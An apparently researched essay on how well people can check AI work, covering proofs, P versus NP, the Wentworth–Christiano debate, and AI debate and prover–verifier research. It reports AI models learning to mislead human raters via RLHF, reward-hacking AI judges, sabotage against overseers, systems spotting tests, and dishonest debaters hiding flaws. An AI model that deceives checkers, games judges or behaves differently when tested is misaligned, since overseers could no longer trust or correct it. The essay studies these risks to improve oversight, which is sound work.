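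Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, hopes that AI systems will become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them. He says language models already patiently explain things in his own field that he didn't know. Some mathematicians now use AI for explanations too. When Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales studies an AI-written paper, he first asks an AI system for the new ideas and the overall picture, and then fills in the details himself. Tao used AI tools for his first summaries of the unit distance constructions.

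The difficulty with Brown's hope is that Lean checks the proof but not the explanation. A summary of a correct proof could still present the wrong idea as the important one. Kerr has the training to catch this by filling in the details, but even an expert has to make sure that the readable argument and the formal one are the same. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said in Quanta Magazine that the formal version of another of Alpöge's 2026 proofs gave people confidence in the statement, but that the effort to digest the proof and connect it to the formal version had "just begun".

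Tao divides mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into the theory and teaching it. He thinks that AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't do the other three by themselves. If he is right, theorems that have been checked but not digested will accumulate.

The organisers of STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, are worried that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). For the 2027 meeting, they limit each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may still use AI for both research and writing.

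The rule requires an explanation from a person, which no proof assistant can supply. But an author can rehearse a video or read from a script that an AI system wrote, and viewers can't interrupt to ask what would happen if one of the assumptions were weaker. The rule also hasn't kept the number of submissions down. The two previous meetings attracted about 800 submissions, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665.

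## When checking is easier than making, and when it is not

Checking a mathematical proof is usually far easier than finding it, and optimists about overseeing AI hope that most work is like this. Computer scientists have an exact version of the idea.

### Puzzles with checkable answers

A problem belongs to the class NP if anyone who has a solution can confirm it with a polynomial amount of computation. One example is Sudoku, in which the player fills in a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Checking a finished grid takes 243 look-ups, nine for each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. A puzzle with 30 clues has 51 empty cells, which can be filled in about 5 × 10⁴⁸ ways. Good players don't try them all, but as the grid grows, the known solving methods slow down far more than checking does.

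Factoring a number can take much more work than checking the factors. One multiplication confirms that 83 times 97 is 8,051, but finding those factors by trying primes in order takes 23 divisions. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP take far more work to solve than to check, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP.

But computer scientists define NP as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even if the conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, it doesn't tell us how many of the jobs people give to AI systems have results that are easy to check.

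A small change to the property being checked can also make the check much harder. A Sudoku should have exactly one solution. The setter can show that it has at least one by producing a finished grid. Showing that there are no others requires ruling out every other way of filling the cells, and nobody knows a quick way to confirm this for grids of every size.

### Programs that stop

John Wentworth, who does research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, gives an example in which making is easier than checking. The task is to write a computer program that halts, meaning it eventually stops. Anyone can do this, for instance by writing a program that prints "hello" and ends. But nobody can write a checker that decides, for every possible program, whether it halts. The argument goes back to Alan Turing in 1936:

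1. Suppose there were such a checker, H. Given any program and any input, it would always output either "halts" or "runs forever", and it would always be right.
2. Somebody could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
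3. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "halts", D runs forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D halts. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Even very short programs can be hard to check. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stop at the first one. Proving that this program never stops means proving the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

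Sudoku differs from Wentworth's example in who chooses the problem. With a Sudoku, somebody else sets the puzzle, and a checker can always ignore the proposed answer and solve it from scratch, so checking never has to be harder than solving. In Wentworth's example, the maker chooses the program and can stick to simple ones, but the checker has to be able to handle any program the maker might choose. An AI system that designs a battery or a power grid also chooses its design, so in this respect it is more like the programmer than the Sudoku player.

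Christiano replies that the checker doesn't have to judge everything. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one he can't be sure will halt, he can send it back. He compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches high. Somebody could deliver a pile so close to six inches that he would need precise instruments and a definition of "high" to check it, but he could just ask for a taller one.

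This is a good reply as long as the checker can tell which cases are doubtful. Wentworth answers that a hostile maker would look for a program that *seems* obviously fine, so the checker would have no reason to send it back. He expects trouble especially when the checker must verify a claim about all inputs, such as that software has no security holes. An attacker needs only one input that the checker overlooked.

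Christiano agrees that finding a hidden hole can be extremely hard, but he thinks confirming one is usually easy once somebody points it out, and other AI systems could do that. As evidence, he mentions a contest in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. In the entries he looked at, a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly after an explanation. Wentworth isn't reassured, because people wouldn't notice the examples that fooled everybody. He adds that juries are notoriously unreliable, even though each side has a lawyer whose job is to point out flaws in the other's case.

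I think Christiano has the stronger argument about software, because someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in. The equivalent proof for a plan to rebuild an electricity grid is less clear. Sending back everything doubtful would also exclude some useful work. For example, programmers can make it obvious that a program will halt by using only loops that run a fixed number of times, but they can't write some useful programs that way.

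### Disagreement about AI plans

Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim in the 2022 list that includes the thirteenth-century air conditioner. Three of its items form an argument:

- Item 28: An AI system that is smarter than people in some domain considers options they don't, so they can't check everything it considers or foresee all the consequences of what it produces.
- Item 29: Those consequences depend on the real world, which people only partly understand. They can't tell whether the consequences will be good by inspecting the output.
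- Item 30: Suppose people want a "pivotal act", a single action drastic enough to protect the world from dangerous AI. If they can't already carry one out, any plan that works must rely on something the AI system knows and they don't. They therefore can't work out all the results of the plan before using it.

He concludes that no plan both saves the world and allows people to check beforehand that it is safe.

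Item 30's inference from "we didn't know this" to "we can't check this" is too quick. The AI system could tell people the missing facts, and they could test each one separately, as the medieval scholar could test whether boiling depends on pressure. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that knowing each fact doesn't reveal everything that will happen when a plan combines them. That is true, but it applies to human plans too.

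Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls Yudkowsky's view "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says it doesn't match experience in research and development, where checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". This is number 19 in a list of disagreements that he says he mostly states without argument, and he gives no examples there.

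Yudkowsky wants to know whether all the consequences of a plan are good, while engineers in a research department usually check a narrower property, such as whether a new alloy is stronger than the old one. Even a fairly narrow property can take many simulations to check when it covers combinations. If a grid has 200 power stations, engineers can simulate the loss of each one in 200 runs. Simulating the loss of every pair takes 19,900 runs and every group of three takes more than 1.3 million, and none of those runs would show whether people can afford the electricity.

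How much harm a missed fault would do also matters. Wentworth says that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. He argues that if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would feel competent to write a paper on those terms either, and that a reasonable chance of catching bad work is enough for people to delegate work to AI. Suppose overseers have a 30% chance of catching each act of sabotage. An AI system that tries ten times then has about a 97% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). This is useful if the overseers can then stop using it. But its first attempt still has a 70% chance of succeeding, and Yudkowsky worries about cases where the first success kills everybody.

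Checking is also harder when the maker is hostile. Suppose a design has 10,000 parts and inspectors examine 500 of them at random. If a careless maker left 100 faulty parts, the inspectors would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. But a saboteur might need only one faulty part, which the inspectors would miss 95% of the time. Nearly all the experience Christiano appeals to is with colleagues and suppliers who weren't trying to destroy the company.

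The two men disagree less than they seem to. Christiano agrees that people have to get AI right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn a lot from failures before then. He also rejects the idea that safety requires a single drastic act. He thinks AI systems can help through many smaller contributions, such as research and convincing demonstrations of the danger, which people could check one at a time. If he is right about that, people may never need the unverifiable plan in item 30, but if he is wrong, ordinary experience in research and development won't help much.

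### One hose or two

Wentworth thinks people miss large faults even when nobody is trying to fool them. His example in April 2022 was the top-rated new portable air conditioner on Amazon.

A portable air conditioner sits inside the room and has to expel heat through a window. A two-hose model draws in outdoor air through one hose, heats it, and blows it out through the other. A one-hose model heats some of the room's own air and blows that out. Outdoor air then leaks into the building to replace it, which undoes some of the cooling on a hot day. Buyers notice the cold air coming out of the machine but don't connect the machine with the warm air coming in elsewhere. Wentworth claimed that if they understood this, they would gladly pay about $20 more for a second hose. He had bought a one-hose model in 2019 without knowing that such models existed, and was confused to find only one hose in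 the box.

Christiano agreed that one-hose models waste some of their cooling, but thought Wentworth was exaggerating. For each unit of air that leaves, the machine removes heat in proportion to the exhaust temperature minus the room temperature. The air that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to the outdoor temperature minus the room temperature. The share of the cooling lost is therefore

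(outdoor − room) / (exhaust − room).

If it is 85°F outdoors (29°C), 70°F in the room and 130°F in the exhaust, the loss is 15/60, or 25%.

Christiano and Wentworth made their predictions before the test. In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, planned to measure how much cooler the room was than the air outdoors, first with one hose and then with two. Christiano expected the difference to be 33% to 43% larger with two hoses. Wentworth gave a 90% chance that it would be at least 50% larger, with a best guess of about 100%.

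Wentworth admitted he had picked the example because it favored his view, so being right about it would be only weak evidence that people generally miss large problems. Being wrong would count against his view, and he said it would make him reconsider parts of his approach to AI. Christiano thought the result would have little bearing on AI.

Wentworth made a second hose out of cardboard and attached it to his own machine. He hung thermometers in the corners of the room, in the middle of each wall and on the ceiling, and put others in the two openings in the window covering and on the balcony. He ran the machine with one hose and with two, at low and high fan speeds, and also took readings with it switched off. It was 85–88°F outdoors for most of the day. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) gives these results:

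| How much cooler the room was than outdoors | One hose | Two hoses | Gain from the second hose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Machine off | 13.1°F | 13.1°F | – |

Both predictions were wrong, apparently because most of the difference Wentworth had chosen to measure did not come from the air conditioner. The room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off (last row), probably because the building warms up slowly and the neighbouring rooms were cool.

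He then compared the room's temperature with its temperature when the machine was off. At high fan speed, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, so the second hose roughly doubled the effect. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had chosen it after seeing the results. Commenters pointed out that he had taken the machine-off readings in the evening, when it was only 82°F outdoors, which makes both cooling effects look too small. If we instead subtract 13.1°F from each of the differences in the table, the second hose improves the cooling by about 63% at high fan speed and 28% at low.

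The high-fan readings therefore give a gain of 19%, 63% or 96%, depending on the analysis. One commenter pointed out that a building takes about a day to adjust to a change in temperature, so each test should have lasted longer. Wentworth also didn't measure humidity, which matters because a machine that draws in damp air uses some of its power to condense water. Christiano later concluded that his original estimate had contained two errors that cancelled out, and that humidity raised the loss to about 35–40%.

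The US Department of Energy's *Test Procedure for Portable Air Conditioners* (2014) already contained better measurements. The department had put six portable air conditioners in a chamber held at 80°F and measured how much heat each one actually removed. When the air leaking in was at 95°F, two of the four one-hose machines heated the chamber. The two-hose machines still cooled it, but by less than half as much as the industry's standard test had indicated. When the leaking air was at 82°F, the one-hose and two-hose machines did about equally well relative to the standard test. So the size of the flaw depends a lot on the weather and on where the replacement air comes from.

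The standard test missed this because it measured the air passing through the machine, not the air leaking into the room. Manufacturers were therefore verifying something other than how well the machine cools a room, which is what people buy it for. DOE also cites a 2008 buying guide in which Consumer Reports found that machines in use delivered only half their rated cooling. The first national efficiency standards for portable air conditioners took effect in January 2025, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, after a court forced the department to publish them.

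This is good evidence that experts can use a poor test for years, even for a simple machine, but weaker evidence for Wentworth's claim about buyers. One commenter knew about two-hose models and bought a one-hose model anyway, because it was cheaper, it was available during a heatwave, and he had to move it every day. Another found that only three of the 694 models on a large Dutch shop's website had two hoses, which makes sense in a country where people need air conditioning for a few days a year. Wentworth's one-hose machine also cooled his room to about 66°F, cooler than many people would want. To find out whether buyers were making a mistake, someone would have to explain the flaw to them and see whether they changed their minds, preferably for a random sample of products.

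I think the test is most useful as an example of how checking goes wrong. Wentworth had a clear question, plenty of thermometers, and critics who had read his plan in advance, but he still chose a measurement that mostly reflected something else. He himself concluded that the first thing people choose to measure is usually the wrong one.

Wentworth didn't change his broader view. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that his disagreement with Christiano about checking explains most of their other disagreements about AI. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. One commenter said that when he researched popular products, he usually discovered clever features he hadn't appreciated.

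Wentworth also gives examples of work that is hard to check even afterwards. In one, 100 people each make a part of an expensive product that fails if any part is wrong. When it fails, the person who made the backup yellow connector still doesn't know whether the connector was good. In another, he is choosing a fridge and can't write down exactly what would make one the best for him. A commenter objects that choosing a fridge isn't a problem in the mathematical sense, so it is misleading to say that it falls outside NP. That seems right, but the buyer still has no exact criteria for checking the choice.

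### How many successful trials are enough

Often the only way to check something is to try it and see. How much a run of successes proves depends on how long it is. If something fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the value of p that would make such a run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

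Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, meaning that a higher rate would have given them less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If there is one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total. If they can run only one trial a day, 30,000 trials would take 82 years.

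Even that may not be enough. If ten million households buy a battery and 1 in 10,000 catches fire, there will be 1,000 fires. To support a rate below 1 in ten million, the manufacturer would have to test 30 million batteries, three times as many as it plans to sell. By the same standard, a plan that has worked once could still have a failure rate of up to 95%, so trial and error is little help with a single irreversible action.

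Engineers who understand a mechanism can often test it with fewer trials. They can overheat or overcharge a few batteries, as Saga's founders overloaded their guns, and use the damage to estimate how the batteries would hold up in ordinary use. But they have much less reason to trust such tests on a design they don't understand, because they need to know which stresses matter and how the damage grows.

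The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, worked reliably only at the temperatures where it had evolved. Suppose testers run 30,000 trials without a failure, but 10% of real use happens in conditions they never tried, where the failure rate is 1%. The overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit they thought they had established. More trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, and neither would running the same program 30,000 times on the same input, which is really one trial.

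An AI system that can tell a test from real use creates a worse problem, because it could behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Suppose it recognises 99% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1% are evidence of how it would behave in real use, so only 300 of the testers' 30,000 trials count, and the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the trials don't support any limit. The testers don't know which case they are in unless they have another way to find out which tests the system recognises.

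Anthropic made some progress on the problem of systems recognising tests when it suppressed the activity that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to do so. Testers can also copy tasks from real use, so that a system has fewer clues that it is being tested. Yudkowsky doubts that watching a capable system's behaviour can reveal anything it is hiding. Christiano thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in weaker systems before it becomes dangerous. That seems worth doing whoever is right, although a method that exposes deception in a weak system may not work on a stronger one.

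### What overseers can check, and when

Some properties are easy to check because people can state them exactly and either the check is short or the maker can supply evidence that makes it short. Examples include whether a Sudoku solution is correct, whether a formal proof is valid, and whether the costs in a plan add up. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that people can often make checking easier by preparing for it, for instance by writing an answer key or a good set of test cases. This doesn't always help much. For example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them.

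Wei also argues that AI systems are easiest to train on tasks whose results people can check quickly and objectively, and expects AI to solve every solvable task of this kind. If so, AI may pull furthest ahead of people where its work is easiest to check, as seems to have happened in mathematics. But training rewards a system for passing the check, which may cover less than people assume. Wei counts a website like Instagram as easy to check because anybody can see whether it works, but users can't see whether it is leaking their passwords.

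Other properties show up only in trials. Nobody can read a design and be sure that a battery won't catch fire in ordinary homes, or that the staff of a new grid will be able to restart it after a blackout. Some trials are very slow. As Wei says, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it was good for people. Overseers can start small and expand only as fast as the results justify.

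People also discover some properties only after the harm has begun, either because nobody thought to look or because somebody hid the fault. No number of refrigerator trials in kitchens would have revealed what chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer. Control software that malfunctions only on a particular date would pass every trial before then. Overseers can limit such harm by preferring designs that they can easily switch off and whose effects they can reverse.

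A property this hard to check can become easier to check. Since chemists worked out how chlorine from refrigerants destroys ozone, they have been able to rule out many new refrigerants just by looking at their formulas. R-134a, the refrigerant in the medieval scholar's lessons, contains no chlorine, so this check does not rule it out.

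## Explanations from a system that may mislead

The medieval scholar had an honest teacher. Suppose instead that a dishonest teacher wanted to sell chlorofluorocarbons, and explained that they can't harm the air because they hardly react with anything. They are very stable, and from this a student could correctly predict that they wouldn't corrode the pipes or poison the household. But the same stability lets them last long enough to reach the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The student would feel that the explanation made sense, and could use it to answer several what-if questions, as long as the teacher chose the questions.

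An AI system can produce misleading explanations without anyone intending it to deceive. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce more of the kinds of output that people rate highly. People give high ratings to answers that convince them, so this training can reward wrong answers that are convincing.

### Wrong answers that look right

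Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much this matters. One small language model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choices. Another wrote Python programs. The researchers asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without telling them which was which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

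| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely improved at either task, but people approved of their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance.

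On the programming task, people in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote. They were also more tangled, so students gave up following the logic and relied on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the student caught only the untrained model's mistake. On the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less.

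The models were small and the judges were short of time. The students weren't careless, though, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding approval. The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had spotted bad code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but here it did little better than guessing.

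Later work found the same weakness in AI judges, which developers use because human ratings are slow and expensive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on competition-style mathematics and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. Its rewards kept rising after its accuracy began to fall, because the model was learning which wrong answers the judge would accept. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that AI judges are easy to exploit in this way, even on school mathematics problems.

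### Setting two systems against each other

If people can't tell when one AI system is misleading them, a second system might point it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game:

1. Two systems get the same question, and each gives an answer. They may agree.
2. They take turns making short statements, in which they can point out flaws in what the other has said.
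3. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, so training encourages each to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose two AI systems debate where a human judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the judge's new passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but can see that each reply answers the one before. Irving and colleagues hope that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

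A debate can also settle a claim that is far too long for the judge to check. Take a calculation that starts with 3 and at each step doubles the number and keeps only the last two digits. After eight steps the correct sequence is 3, 6, 12, 24, 48, 96, 92, 84, 68. Debater A makes a mistake at step six and claims that the final number is 28. Debater B disagrees, and they search for the mistake by repeatedly halving the stretch in dispute:

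1. A has to give the number after four steps. A gives 48 and B accepts it, so the mistake must come later.
2. A gives 82 as the number after six steps. B rejects it, so the mistake is at step five or six.
3. A gives 96 as the number after five steps. B accepts it, so they now disagree only about step six.

The judge doubles 96, gets 192, keeps 92 and rules against A. If A had told the truth and B had objected anyway, the judge would have found the last step correct and B would have lost.

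Each round halves the stretch in dispute, so eight steps take three rounds (2³ = 8) and a million steps take 20, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. After ten rounds, fewer than 1,000 of the million steps are still in dispute. So if the designer of a new electricity grid reports the result of a million-step simulation, the judge has to check only one of the steps.

### What the theory promises

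Irving and colleagues also worked out which problems debate could settle in theory. A judge who checks one system's answer can handle problems in NP, the class that includes Sudoku. With a debater on each side, the judge can handle questions of the form "Is there a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge still sides with x?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

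The result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is a polynomial-time program that runs without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

Later theorists have reduced how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) has one debater write down every intermediate result of a calculation and the other point to a faulty one. For a calculation with a million logic gates, the judge needs to read only 23 bits: 20 to identify the disputed gate, and three for its two inputs and its output. This version still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The earlier *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption for the honest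 debater, which needs only a polynomial amount of computation even if its opponent uses exponentially more, but it requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge.

Human judges also make mistakes, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a checker who sometimes gets a check wrong. When the whole verdict depends on the last step, a judge who gets one check in ten wrong will give the wrong verdict in one debate in ten, however good the debaters are.

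### Flaws that neither side can find

In the doubling example, B could find A's mistake because B could work out the right number at each halfway point. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", for which the honest side can't do this.

Suppose a large number is the product of two big primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and splits the claim in two: it has no factors below some number X, and none from X upwards. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. Whichever part the honest debater disputes, the dishonest one splits again, and so on. They will almost certainly end on a small range that contains no factors, and the judge will side with the dishonest debater.

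The honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble. They were more worried by debates they had run between people on physics questions, such as what happens to an iceberg or a ball on a string. The dishonest debater could regularly build an argument with an error that was very hard to locate. One method was to choose a claim that would be true if the wrong answer were right, and that had about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater argued for that claim, then repeated the process. After enough rounds, the debater either was defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

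Honest arguments can look much like misleading ones. One of their honest arguments already had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written out, and a mistake in any of many parts could have ruined it. Either way, the judge sees a long argument, one side that trusts it, and another that says it must contain a mistake somewhere. Checking a few parts at random rarely helps, just as random inspections would usually miss a saboteur's one faulty part.

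Barnes and Christiano had found ways to counter several simpler tricks. For example, when a debater made a vague claim and later changed what it meant, the opponent could question a saved copy of that debater that hadn't seen the rest of the debate. They had no way to counter obfuscated arguments. They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough for the debaters to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws.

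### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to deal with the problem by changing who has to find the mistake. One system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, only estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then identifies whether a probability is too high or too low, chooses one claim to pursue, and splits that claim in turn. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check. The prover earns points for correctly identifying whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low.

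Suppose a dishonest prover splits the factoring claim into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. The dishonest prover would have won the older kind of debate this way. Here, the estimator doesn't know which range contains the factor, so it gives each one a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know either, so it can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable, and it gains very little whichever range it pursues.

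But an honest prover could now lose, because an estimator can cast a little doubt on every part of a good argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *ρ-stable*, which means that if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the claim is that most studies did. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If exactly a quarter are wrong, chosen at random, each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the claim is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make it certain that one is wrong, so ρ is 100. A long mathematical proof is such a chain, but a proof assistant can check it. A case for a new power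 grid might be closer to the drug example if it relies on many separate tests.

An honest prover can win if its argument is stable and it knows whether the smaller claims it makes are true. If the argument isn't stable, a dishonest prover still can't expect to win, so the method errs by rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. Overseers would usually prefer that kind of error, although they would sometimes turn down a design that worked.

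The estimator is supposed to need only somewhat more computing power than the prover. However, the bound on its work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. The factor is 64 when q is two and about a billion when q is ten. The paper's first version also had an error in the definition of stability in its main theorem. Mathematically minded readers could easily have missed it, but three of the current authors found it and published a correction in 2026.

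### How judges have done so far

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see a passage that the debaters could quote from. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found much weaker benefits when the judge could see everything. Debate was good at bringing out hidden evidence in these experiments, but it was less clear that it helped judges assess evidence they could already see.

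Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the harder case in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The last column gives the gain over consultancy in a score that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate, in points |
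|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |

Debate helped most clearly in three of the five pairings, including one whose judge could solve only an eighth of the puzzles itself. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than the back-and-forth that followed.

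The capability gap can still weaken oversight. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), who measured the gap with chess-style ratings. Across four oversight games, overseers succeeded less often as the system they oversaw got stronger. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but its rate fell too.

Debate may be more useful during training. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy no longer collapsed. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. A weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the model reply to the critic made up for this. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because it otherwise wrote longer and longer objections and won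 almost every time, since the judge favored length.

Human judges have had more modest success. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five versions of an experiment with 507 people on unfamiliar technical subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half began with a false belief about the subject. After people read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

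Although 57.6% is an improvement, random guessing would get 50%. The debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen by almost nine points if everybody had dropped their old beliefs and guessed. Debate probably did more than that, but perhaps not much more. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, for example, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been chance.

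All these experiments used questions with known answers, but overseers won't know the answers to theirs. To get around this, Leike (2023) suggests in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that researchers plant a flaw in a copy of a real answer and show each judge one version at random to see who finds the flaw. In an earlier experiment of this kind, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by an AI system. The method works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the ones an AI system would make.

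### Training a system to be checkable

Another approach is to train the explainer to give answers that a weaker checker can follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems, using what they call a prover–verifier game. A strong model gets a reward when a small model accepts its solution, which must be correct when the strong model plays a "helpful" prover and wrong when it plays a "sneaky" one. The small model learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the two models train in turn.

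As training went on, people with little time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, which had become more convincing. The method therefore helps people only if they get their answers from the helpful prover. It also needs an answer key during training so the small model can learn which solutions are wrong.

Training a model to give legible answers can make it less accurate. The model that Kirchner and colleagues trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than one they trained only to be correct. This makes sense, because a reward for being easy to check discourages correct solutions that the checker can't follow. Irving and colleagues expected that debate might involve a similar trade-off, but thought we might not want answers that nobody can explain. Rejecting such answers seems right for a power grid but too strict for a factorisation,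 which anyone can check by multiplying.

### Blind spots, collusion and matters of judgment

A debate gives the judge better arguments, but the verdict still depends on how well the judge chooses between them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and picked the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The experiment included only debates in which a trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so an average trick might have a smaller effect. But training a system against human judges would also select for tricks that work.

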